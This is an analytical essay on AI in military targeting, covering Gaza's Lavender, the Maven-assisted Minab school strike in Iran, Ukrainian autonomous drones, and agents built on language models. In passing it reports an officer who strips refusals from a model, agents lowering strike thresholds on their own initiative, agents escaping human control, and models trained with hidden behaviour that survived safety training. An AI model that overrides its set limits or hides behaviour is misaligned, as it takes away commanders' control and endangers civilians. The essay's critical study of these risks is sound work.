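Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, worry about how years of accepting machines' recommendations will affect officers. They draw on Aristotle, who thought people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. He distinguished technical skill from practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well what to do.

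Ringquist and Thompson argue that a commander develops practical wisdom by deliberating, and that if he regularly takes the machine's answer instead, he forms a habit of deferring to it. They call the resulting loss of practical wisdom moral deskilling, and argue that it could happen even if the machine made decisions more accurate. They use Aristotle's idea of weakness of will (*akrasia*) to describe the temptation to take the quick answer at the expense of developing one's own judgement. But they also consider it imprudent for an officer to habitually refuse a tool that would improve her decisions.

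Ringquist and Thompson offer no measurements to support this argument. They discuss Israel's use of AI in Gaza but say that assessing whether it deskilled the leaders involved is beyond the scope of their article. The West Point experiment and the Air Force's DASH experiments in Las Vegas could not have detected a slow loss of skill either, because the cadets took the survey once, typically in 12 minutes, and each DASH event lasts about two weeks.

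To measure deskilling, an army would have to test officers without the software, once before they started using it and again after a few years, and compare them with officers who had never used it. This would be fairly easy for identifying aircraft. A test of practical wisdom would have no answer key, so senior officers would have to mark the decisions, and they might disagree about which were wise.

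Some skills may be worth losing. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) points out that early pilots needed constant physical effort to keep an aircraft stable, a task machines now handle. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, an F/A-18 pilot keeps her hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and her corrections would make a crash more likely. Kahn suggests that AI could similarly free officers to spend more time on larger choices, such as how to comply with the law of war.

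The catapult is an easy case because everyone agrees what a good launch is, whereas people disagree about how much danger to bystanders is acceptable. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over settled tasks and leave the difficult judgements to people, but officers may learn to make difficult judgements by first making many ordinary ones. If software handles the ordinary ones, armies will need another way to give officers practice.

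### What helps?

The most common safeguard is to require a person's approval. Kahn argues that this creates a false sense of security, because the person approving a machine's output may not be able to judge it. A reviewer who catches only a tenth of the errors still satisfies the requirement, and the army can blame them for the errors they miss.

Kahn recommends better testing, clearer doctrine and rigorous training, but she reports no trials of them. There is some evidence about software design. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations of the output can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

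In both aircraft experiments, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have reduced automation bias. An analyst who opens a list of nominated targets sees the machine's answer first, so she may be more prone to that bias than the cadets were. Neither experiment tested this, since no participant saw the advice first. The comparison would be simple to make, and if answering first helps, armies could adopt it for any decision that allows a few extra seconds.

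A second reviewer would also help catch errors, but would wrongly reject some correct cases too. If two people each catch half of the errors independently, they let through 2.5 of the original 10. But if either can block a strike, and each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the correct cases, together they reject almost 9 of the 90. The improvement shrinks if both look at the same score on the same screen, because they will then tend to miss the same errors.

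A headquarters can work out these figures for its own staff only if it knows how many errors they catch. It could find out by including recommendations it knows to be wrong in exercises and counting how many the staff accept. The exercises would also need enough correct recommendations to count how many the staff wrongly reject, because otherwise a reviewer could get the best score by rejecting everything.

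## What has happened to human judgement in recent wars?

The evidence on human judgement in recent wars comes mostly from leaks, official statements and wreckage, because nobody plants known errors in a real target list to test whether reviewers catch them. Three cases have produced a good deal of evidence: Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza, the American air campaign against Iran in 2026, and drones in Ukraine that can finish an attack after losing their radio link.

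### Gaza: 37,000 names

After Hamas-led groups attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli commanders constantly pressed intelligence staff for more targets, according to an officer quoted by Ynetnews. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call, drew on interviews with six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said the AI system Lavender marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

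According to GZERO Media, the army loaded data on known Hamas operatives, such as their locations, phone records and social media profiles, into the software, which looked for other people who resembled them. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100, according to EPIS Think Tank. The training data included profiles of staff at the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A source who had worked with the training team did not consider these staff militants and warned that using their profiles made the system more likely to pick out civilians.

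A separate system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and showed when they had entered their family homes. The army usually attacked them there at night, with their families present, because intelligence staff found it easier to locate people at home.

A person still had to authorise each bombing. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on a target, just long enough to check that it was a man. The army knew that about 10 per cent of the names were errors, and that some of the people had only a loose connection with militant groups or none.

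One officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, at 20 seconds each, but would need three years at ten minutes each. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people by mistake, and checking their sex would have removed only the women among them.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who might be one. It said that its directives required analysts to verify every target independently, and that commanders had to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024)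 cites Israeli academics who similarly say that Lavender was only a preliminary step before staff in a "target room" reviewed each case.

The two accounts of human review could both be partly true. The IDF describes what its directives required, while Abraham's sources describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. An army can require independent checks without giving anyone time to make them. But the accounts contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a militant. Abraham points to a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, argued under a pen name for a machine that would generate thousands of targets and remove a "human bottleneck". The book makes Abraham's account more plausible, but it doesn't show how the army used Lavender.

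Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools Israel was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

### Who chose the error rate?

A competing reading of the same reports attributes the deaths less to the software than to commanders' choice of how much confidence to require. According to Ynetnews, the army approved wide use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and put the system's accuracy at 90 per cent. Somebody therefore knew the approximate error rate and decided it was acceptable.

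People also decided whom to look for. An article in The Conversation points out that users can define the features that make someone a target as strictly or as loosely as they like. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of people marked kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Fortune (2024) reports that before the war, the army had allowed such killings only for senior operatives it had assessed thoroughly. Extending them to junior members was a policy change that no algorithm required.

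The most important choice may have been how many bystanders the army was willing to kill. Abraham reports that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The IDF says that it does not assess harm by category when it approves individual strikes. If an army attacked 100 people from such a list, ten of whom were there by mistake, and each strike also killed five bystanders, the strikes would kill 510 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent ten of the strikes and 60 of the deaths, while limiting each strike to two bystander deaths would prevent 300 deaths.

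This reading supports the view that AI makes judgement more important, because a few decisions about criteria and limits determined so much. But the software also gave commanders more options. To attack junior operatives at home on this scale, an army needs a long list of them and must know where they live. Analysts working by hand would have taken far longer to compile that list.

The reading also depends on commanders having understood the risk they were accepting, but an average can hide weak cases. Suppose 80 of the 100 people on a list are each 95 per cent likely to be militants and the other 20 are each only 70 per cent likely. The list is 90 per cent accurate overall, but an officer who approves all of it on that basis accepts a 30 per cent chance of error for each of those 20 people, probably without realising it.

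### Iran: 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest public account of how they used it. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and lets users coordinate an operation from choosing targets to commanding the forces involved. Staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, but much of this work took several minutes with Maven.

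Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of the model. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Ranking targets by importance requires some assumption about the campaign's goals. Outsiders would have to see Claude's instructions to know how far the ranking reflected the commanders' priorities and how far it reflected Claude's training.

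People decided to go to war and set the pace. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Intelligence analysts, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders traditionally all help assess a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

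An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about strategy, divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. This is the average gap between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target. If 50 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and staff had drawn up at least part of the list before the war began. The 86-second average reflects the headquarters' workload, but the minutes that Maven took to prepare a list are better evidence of how much human scrutiny had disappeared.

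The essay is more convincing about which questions officers skip when they are rushed. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser then asks "should we?" In the essay's hypothetical example, an enemy commander can lawfully be killed, but he is in contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. An officer with a few minutes and a legal justification already drafted could easily approve the strike without learning of the talks.

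### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that was once part of the base. Satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated the two by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website.

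An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database targeting staff relied on. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed the entry into Maven with other potential targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent information, though the officials did not know why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. A year earlier, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde had described the wider danger in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (2025), borrowing the economist Dan Davies's term "accountability sinks" for technologies and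 processes onto which people offload responsibility for results. Some staff seem to have relied on Maven in this way at Minab.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's own team had gone from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. A reviewer might have asked about the site, but nobody can be sure that a review would have caught the mistake.

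The pace made old data more dangerous. Suppose one target in 200 in a database is out of date in this way. A force that strikes 20 targets a day will hit one such site every ten days on average, and after the first disaster it can stop and check the rest. A force that strikes 1,000 on the first day will hit about five before anyone investigates the first. Checking the database before the war is therefore much more important for the faster force.

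Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This gives some support to the argument in War on the Rocks that armies could use AI to challenge targets as well as propose them. It also suggests that at least some of the checking could have been automated before the war if it had been given enough priority.

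### Does any official finding tie AI to the strike?

Reporting up to late October 2026 shows no published official finding that AI caused or contributed to the Minab strike. The strongest evidence of a link comes from the officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg. They said overreliance on AI was one of several failures, along with old intelligence, rushed planning and the staff cuts. But they spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon has not released the report, so outsiders can't check how much weight it gives each failure.

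The officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, but had not set a date. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release.

On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in the strike, because it had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The mission said this failure "went beyond negligence". As the press reported it, the finding concerns American conduct and does not attribute the strike to AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding, though it could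 help later attempts to bring a case in international courts.

The congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September, which Oliverio covered, did not settle what caused the Minab strike either, since a hearing only collects testimony. But the strike illustrates Anna Mysyshyn's remark at the hearing about the approval button, because whoever approved the school as a target may not have known that another system held a note about the walls.

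Former military officials told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame, because people had curated the old data. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both statements may be correct, but they don't rule out that the software contributed. A person making the final decision on a target can take a machine's recommendation as a sign that somebody has checked the data.

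### Ukraine: after the link is lost

Jamming has been the main reason for giving drones more autonomy in Ukraine. An attack usually fails if jamming cuts the pilot's video link in the last few hundred metres, so Ukrainian manufacturers sell "last mile" modules that steer the drone the rest of the way.

The pilot may leave the software much or little to decide. In the simplest arrangement, the pilot finds a vehicle on the video, decides to attack it and locks the software on to it, and the software only has to keep it in view. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a more autonomous arrangement, in which the pilot guides the drone to an area and the drone searches for a target by itself. The pilot still chooses the place and the moment, and somebody has loaded the examples the software uses to recognise a target, but nobody chooses the individual vehicle.

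Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* describes large trials that Ukraine's defence ministry ran with Brave1, a government technology programme. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Little is likely to change in that time, although a soldier could raise his hands or a civilian car pull alongside.

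The interval can be much longer. UNN's expert gives the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres on its own, which takes 80 minutes at 150 kilometres an hour. He warns that an error on the way could make the drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians. He expects armies to keep operators in the short and medium term.

The figure of a tenfold rise in strikes comes from the ministry and Brave1, which both promote the technology. Without the starting number, it is hard to tell how common such strikes are. The total may also include strikes by two kinds of drone, those that follow a vehicle chosen by a pilot and those that choose their own target. Only the second kind takes the choice of target away from a person.

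Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. If the software needed less certainty before attacking, it would find more hidden vehicles but also attack more civilian vehicles and more objects that only looked like vehicles. A pilot with a working video link can sometimes fly closer to check.

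The best evidence of a drone choosing its own target comes from an attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, when a Russian drone heading for a petrol station hit a wall and killed three civilians. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, a Norwegian summary of a New York Times report, says Ukrainian investigators think the Russian military programmed the drone with an approximate target. They think its software was then meant to recognise objects such as propane tanks and steer towards them without a pilot.

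*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the drone's wreckage, with its object-recognition code unencrypted and readable. Investigators can therefore see what kinds of object the drone was built to detect, which is part of what its programmers decided. The code is weaker evidence about the final seconds, because the drone hit a wall. The findings also come from only one side in the war.

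### How the cases compare

The four senses in which judgement can be important give different results, even within one war.

| Sense of importance | Gaza | Iran | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of good judgement | High in setting criteria and civilian limits, low in a 20-second check | High in setting the pace and checking the database | High before the link fails, none afterwards |
| Decisions people take | One brief approval for each target, by Abraham's account | Final approval by people, with far less staff work behind it | One choice per drone, of a vehicle or only of an area |
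| Reach of a decision | One definition of an operative affected up to 37,000 people | One order led to more than 1,000 targets in a day | Usually one drone and one target |
| Responsibility | The IDF says commanders assess every strike, and its critics doubt it | Nobody has publicly accepted it for Minab | Easier to trace if a crew picked the target |

In Gaza and Iran, decisions at the top had much wider effects, while the people who approved individual targets had less chance to affect the result. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected authority to concentrate at the top wherever commanders could specify their judgement in advance, and these two campaigns fit that prediction better than their forecast about corporals. But Bode's objection also applies. Whoever failed to connect two databases, probably without thinking about schools, had more influence on the Minab strike than many of the people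 whose approval the procedure required.

In Ukraine, a pilot who locks a drone on to a vehicle makes almost the same decision as one who steers it all the way, except that she can't call off the strike at the last moment. The change is larger when the drone searches an area for targets, because she is then making a decision about whatever happens to be there.

### The missing comparison

We can't tell from this evidence whether AI made the campaigns better or worse, because we can't observe the same campaigns without it. Without a list of names, a government determined to destroy Hamas almost regardless of the consequences might have bombed whole districts, or it might have attacked fewer homes. In Ukraine, if a drone couldn't finish its own attack, the attack might fail, or troops might fire artillery over a wider area instead.

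American forces made similar mistakes long before Maven. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which they had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply office, and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to check targets did not have the embassy's correct location, and that nobody in the review process caught the error. That campaign lasted 78 days and allowed far more time for review than Centcom had in February 2026. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde also recall that American precision strikes in the Iraq War failed to kill the senior leaders they were aimed at and killed more than 100 bystanders. Old data and weak review can produce such disasters without AI. At Minab, AI may have added speed and led some staff to believe that the software was doing the checking.

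The public record is also skewed towards failures. A destroyed school is hard to hide, but a strike that an officer cancelled because the software showed her a playground would leave nothing for a journalist to find. Abraham's sources spoke because the practice troubled them, and officers who thought the system worked well had less reason to speak. Armies could correct some of this by retesting past target lists. For example, Centcom could run the February list through the checks that Palantir has since added, give the same list to analysts without the software, and compare how many civilian sites each method finds and how long each takes.

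## Can judgement be exercised in advance, and do AI agents change that?

In Gaza and Iran, people made some of the most important choices, such as how broadly to define a Hamas operative, before anyone looked at an individual target. Some writers conclude that AI moves judgement earlier rather than removing it.

Armies have always made some judgements in advance. Rules of engagement tell soldiers when they may fire, and planners list hospitals that nobody may bomb. Software gives people more ways to do this, such as picking the training images, setting the threshold, or confining a system to open desert, where it could hit fewer people by mistake.

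*"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on how armies command their forces, uses Boutin and Woodcock's list of what human control requires. Much of the list is work that people do before a mission, such as learning how the system behaves in its surroundings, writing explicit rules for its use, and checking its exact objectives, targets and restrictions. The paper finds that standard army procedures already give commanders an acceptable, though not absolute, level of control.

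### The white van

In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues that the moment before a strike is the worst time to rely on human judgement. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers know little else. Any white van they see could be harmless or full of explosives, so they look at how it moves, when it appears, and whether it departs from local habits.

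Santoro disputes the common claim that nobody can write this kind of judgement into software. He argues that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the person is relying on intuition under stress, which he considers a poor reason to overrule a machine. He adds that if a situation is too unfamiliar for a model trained on extensive operational data, one tired operator with seconds to decide will probably misjudge it too.

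Someone still has to balance missed threats against wrongful strikes. Santoro thinks this balance should be decided in advance and reflect doctrine, rules of engagement, and legal and political accountability. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a drift in the kinds of target it attacked, instead of approving each strike.

His case for consistency is strong. If two officers apply different thresholds, the people in two identical vans face different risks depending on who is on duty. Lawyers and ministers can also examine a written threshold before anyone dies.

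His argument about cues is weaker, because he assumes that the operator knows no more than the system does. A soldier beside the road may hear wedding music that the drone cannot pick up. Even a reviewer who is less accurate than the software can be useful if she tends to catch errors it misses. A sensible cue can also be too rare to appear in any training data.

The right balance also varies from case to case. Suppose a commander normally treats killing the innocent as nine times as bad as stopping a bomb is good, which gives a threshold of 90 per cent. If the van is heading for a crowded checkpoint, stopping a real bomb might be worth nine times as much as usual, and the threshold falls to 50 per cent. A decision made in advance therefore has to be a rule that covers different circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether it is market day or whether a hospital is nearby, make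 1,024 combinations. No committee will discuss them all, so the software will have to infer most of the answers from the few that people give it.

### One threshold and 3,000 strikes

Suppose the earlier example has 10,000 vehicles instead of 100, in the same proportions. The software scores 2,000 of them at 0.95, 3,000 at 0.8 and 5,000 at 0.14. A strict threshold of 0.9 leads to 2,000 strikes, and a lenient one of two-thirds leads to 5,000. Choosing the lenient threshold adds 3,000 strikes, about 600 of which would hit civilian vehicles.

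If 100 officers each handled 100 of the vehicles, a lenient officer would add only 30 strikes, about six of them on civilian vehicles. If each officer were equally likely to be lenient or strict, together they would add about 300 strikes on civilian vehicles, and rarely fewer than 230 or more than 370. One person with the same odds, deciding for all the vehicles, would add either about 600 or none. The average is the same, but the result depends on one person's values.

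That person's decision deserves much more attention than any officer's decision did. If ten people spent a 40-hour week discussing the threshold, their 400 hours would come to eight minutes for each of the 3,000 strikes, which is more than many reviewers get for a single target. The group could use that time to hear from lawyers and people who know the area. The danger is that a contractor picks 0.8 in an afternoon because the demonstration looked better at that setting.

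A central threshold also affects mission command, in which a senior officer explains what she wants to achieve and why, and her subordinates decide how to do it. If software applies headquarters' threshold everywhere, a lieutenant who knows that farmers will be on the road that morning may be unable to act on that knowledge. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected AI to give junior leaders more political and moral choices, but those leaders need the authority to make them.

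*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a US Army War College article, argues that AI can support initiative at the front. It describes a commander named Shevchenko who receives one alert about a suspected armoured column three kilometres to the north. Shevchenko requests a strike through DELTA, a Ukrainian battle-management system, without studying the full video feeds, while analysts at headquarters work through the rest of the data.

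Shevchenko, the commander in this scene, keeps the initiative and gains time. But the software selected the alert and suggested that the column might mark an artillery staging point. If it had left out a report of refugees on the same road, Shevchenko would have shown the same initiative with a worse result.

An army could preserve some initiative by letting junior officers raise the threshold in their own area but not lower it. A lieutenant responsible for 100 vehicles who raised it from two-thirds to nine-tenths would cancel 30 strikes. Headquarters would still control the maximum risk to civilians, but an overcautious lieutenant could let real attackers through.

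### Who makes the advance decision?

Engineers, contractors and vendors may have made many of the choices before the commander sees the system, even though officially she sets the threshold and lawyers tell her what the law allows.

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws attention to integrators, the people who fit a system into an organisation and explain developers and users to each other. If integrators do their job well, nobody notices them. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame a design fault or user error and overlook the integrators' work.

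Whoever designs a display can settle a moral question for the commander, even if the display shows every vehicle. Suppose an integrator replaces the scores with colours, and all 5,000 vehicles scored above 0.75 appear in green. A strict commander who saw the scores would have struck only the 2,000 vehicles at 0.95, for a net gain of 1,000*B*, where *B* is the benefit of hitting one hostile vehicle. With colours, she can't tell those 2,000 from the other green vehicles, so she must strike all 5,000, for a net loss of 2,000*B*, or none.

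Users may well ask for this kind of simplicity. Müller and colleagues cite work on American military planning software in 2003, whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided more flexible but complex options. An integrator who refuses such a request may be a contractor refusing a general. Müller and colleagues warn that powerful users can overrule or dismiss integrators, who may keep quiet about risks as a result.

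They focus mainly on decisions about whether to go to war, where learning from mistakes is especially hard. They compare AI with secret codes. In 1943, the Japanese navy trusted its codes enough to transmit Admiral Yamamoto's flight plans, and the Americans decrypted the plans and shot down his aircraft. That failure was easy to recognise afterwards, but if a government attacks first on AI's advice, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had waited. Mistaken strikes leave clearer evidence, though uncovering it often takes a long investigation.

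The three researchers recommend compulsory training for integrators, contracts that reflect the job's importance, and required discussions with users. These measures would help integrators speak up, but an army would still need to say who decides when an integrator and a general disagree. The army could also record who chose each setting and why, which would make it easier to apply Santoro's idea of graduated accountability to engineers and procurement officers as well as soldiers.

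Vendors also decide in advance what their models will refuse to do. Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, says in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that vendors build in refusals to limit their liability or to follow a foreign government's rules. He runs a Chinese model at home and removes refusals that get in his way. He suggests that military engineers could remove refusals too and retrain models on the law of war, and that officials would then test the models before any unit used them. This would move part of the judgement from a company to the engineers who choose the training material and the officials who choose the tests.

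### When software interprets the order

All of this assumes that a system will apply the decision people gave it. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that agents built on language models undermine this assumption. Davidovic is a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, and chief ethics officer at BABL AI.

Davidovic's main example is sensor fusion, which combines readings from many sensors into one picture. The American defence company Anduril sells a platform, Lattice, that does this and can also send tasks to drones and weapons. She finds no public evidence that Lattice is built around a language model, but she expects armed forces to use agents for such work.

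Suppose a radar measures a truck at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures it at 38. Older software needs engineers to write rules for reconciling each pair of sensors. An agent could work out from the context that both readings come from the same truck. A commander could also tell it in plain language that a hostage may be on one of several trucks. The agent might then match a little blue in the images from three cameras to the hostage's clothes, although nobody had programmed it to look for blue.

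Davidovic identifies four features that make agents useful for this work. Each can also change something that people thought they had settled in advance.

| Feature | Davidovic's example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The agent remembers that shade altered a vehicle's colour last time, so it accepts a lower confidence level without asking anyone | The threshold, and when a person must be consulted |
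| Interpretation | It reads a patrol's report of a "small convoy" alongside drone video of four vehicles, and treats the mismatch as important | What the rules and reports mean in practice |
| Goal-directed behaviour | It divides "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears | The commander's priorities |
| Dynamic memory | It raises its estimate of the threat in a quiet area because a similar pattern came before an ambush | How the agent behaves compared with when people tested it |

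Agents undermine advance judgement most directly when they act on their own initiative. If a commander sets the threshold at 0.9 and an agent decides that 0.8 is enough in these conditions, the agent adds the same 3,000 strikes that a lenient commander would have added, even though the written threshold is still 0.9.

Davidovic proposes a minimum test, which is that human judgement must be an important part of the explanation and justification for what happened, meaning that we would mention it early if someone asked why. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine why a force hits one target and not another. If agents do this work, she argues, human judgement no longer has much effect in that part of the kill chain.

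She considers the objection that people exercise judgement when they develop and test the agent. She accepts that a person doesn't need to decide at every step, but thinks human intentions can become too remote from the result to explain it. An agent that divides up goals and uses its memory to change its plans may do something that neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions explain. She acknowledges that one of the most important questions in the debate is how remote those intentions can be before they no longer explain the result.

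Another objection is that people could supervise agents as they work. Davidovic replies that agents process too much, too quickly, for people to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI system. The supervisor would then be judging whether that system was working properly, rather than whether to attack a truck.

Her opponents can also point out that a person usually makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld a video that proves his alibi. To explain the wrongful charge, we would look at what the officer withheld rather than at who filed it.

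The comparison shows why final approval can be a weak safeguard, but human analysts have also always filtered what commanders see. When an agent does the filtering, there may be no analyst whose judgement explains an omission and who can answer questions about it. Davidovic's argument is therefore stronger against an agent that replaces a whole team of analysts than against one that only matches radar tracks while people do the rest. She limits her conclusion to some uses of agents, and thinks human judgement can still reduce the risks of simpler systems, such as object recognition in one-way attack drones.

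She considers a ban on agents in data fusion and battle management, but thinks it unrealistic because armed forces and companies are already adopting them. Instead, she wants governments to stop treating human judgement as a main safeguard where it cannot be effective. She also calls for new testing methods, including tests of people and machines together, and for limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. These limits would depend on whether the purpose of that judgement was safety, responsibility, dignity or institutional stability.

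She also proposes stronger oversight, including parts of the system that no language model interprets. For example, ordinary code could block every strike scored below 0.9, whatever reasons the agent gave. But the code would protect civilians only if the score were reliable. The agent that combines the evidence may also produce the score, and it could give 0.92 instead of 0.8 by putting too much weight on a memory of last week.

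### Can people keep agents within limits?

*The Controllability Trap* (2026) accepts that agents can escape human control in ways that earlier military automation could not, and identifies six such failures. It proposes ways to prevent, detect and correct each one, along with measurements of control and duties for five institutional actors. On this view, armies can measure and restore control, instead of assuming that an agent is either under control or not.

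Nichols takes a more practical approach and thinks officers should command agents as they command subordinates, by giving them a clear intent, certifying them for particular missions, and setting limits and abort conditions in advance. He proposes year-long trials in which each unit of agents would have ten human members, including a lawyer to set boundaries before missions and an officer responsible for technical certification. The units would record model versions, orders, the tasks agents gave one another, and every human intervention. The commander would be accountable for everything the unit does, since nobody can punish an agent.

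He has a good reason for certifying agents by mission. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes people about 30 hours, but it twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older could do. An officer who knew only that it was generally capable could easily give it a job it does badly.

An agent could pass its certification tests and still misbehave later. Nichols notes that Anthropic deliberately trained models with hidden behaviour that survived safety training. Many agents might also share such a fault because they run on the same model. Nichols's own experience of commanding agents comes from a hobby, in which they look for cheap computer hardware and he loses his own money when they fail.

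Nichols wants the trials to begin with intelligence and cyber operations and to "hold the line before kinetic force", meaning physical attacks. But Davidovic thinks intelligence analysis is where agents displace much of the judgement about whom to attack. An agent that controls no weapon can still determine which van appears on a commander's screen. Nichols's limit would meet her objection only if people also controlled how the agents' findings entered the targeting process.

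An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) describes another approach, called SYNTHComm. It separates the parts of an agent's behaviour that should change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, from those that adapt quickly to local events. This could stop an agent from rewriting its orders during a battle, but the agent might still change how it interprets them.

### When is advance judgement real?

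A person who sets a threshold has judged the later strikes only if she had a fair idea of what she was authorising and could stop them if she was wrong. That requires a foreseeable setting, a known error rate and a short duration.

**A foreseeable setting** is one that resembles the conditions people considered when they made the decision. The officer who chose a score of 0.9 based on winter tests had not judged what would happen at harvest time, when the same score carried five times the risk of a wrong strike. Advance judgement is easier for a ship's missile defences on the open sea than for drones over a town.

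**A known error rate** requires tests in the setting where the system will be used. To be 95 per cent confident that a system is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, testers need about 300 independent cases without a mistake. Ten settings would require about 3,000. If an agent's memory changes its behaviour after every mission, the test results may soon no longer apply. Resetting its memory would keep them relevant but remove one of the reasons for using an agent.

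**A short duration** leaves less time for the facts to change. Suppose a civilian vehicle enters the target area once an hour on average. The chance that one arrives is about 0.5 per cent during the last 18 seconds of a drone's flight, and about 74 per cent during an 80-minute flight. The person who launches the drone makes a very different decision in each case, even if the drone and the threshold are the same.

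**The power to stop** depends on how quickly people learn of mistakes. Suppose they expect 5 per cent of strikes to be wrong, but the true rate is 25 per cent. A rule to stop if at least 4 of the first 20 strikes are wrong would detect the problem about 77 per cent of the time. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the rule would cause a false alarm less than 2 per cent of the time. A force making 1,000 strikes a day completes 20 in under half an hour. If it takes a day to find out what the strikes hit, about 250 will have been wrong by then, so the force needs to pause after the first 20 until it has the results. Santoro's monitors would need reliable reports from the ground and the authority to order that pause.

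*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) turns similar conditions into a score. It rates how well a state understands a system, how well it can predict, override and later audit the system, and how much time it has to intervene. Prediction scores zero if the people authorising the system cannot tell how it will select targets, and one if they can list all the targets in advance. The ability to override makes up 30 per cent of the total, which the paper presents as a design choice rather than an established standard.

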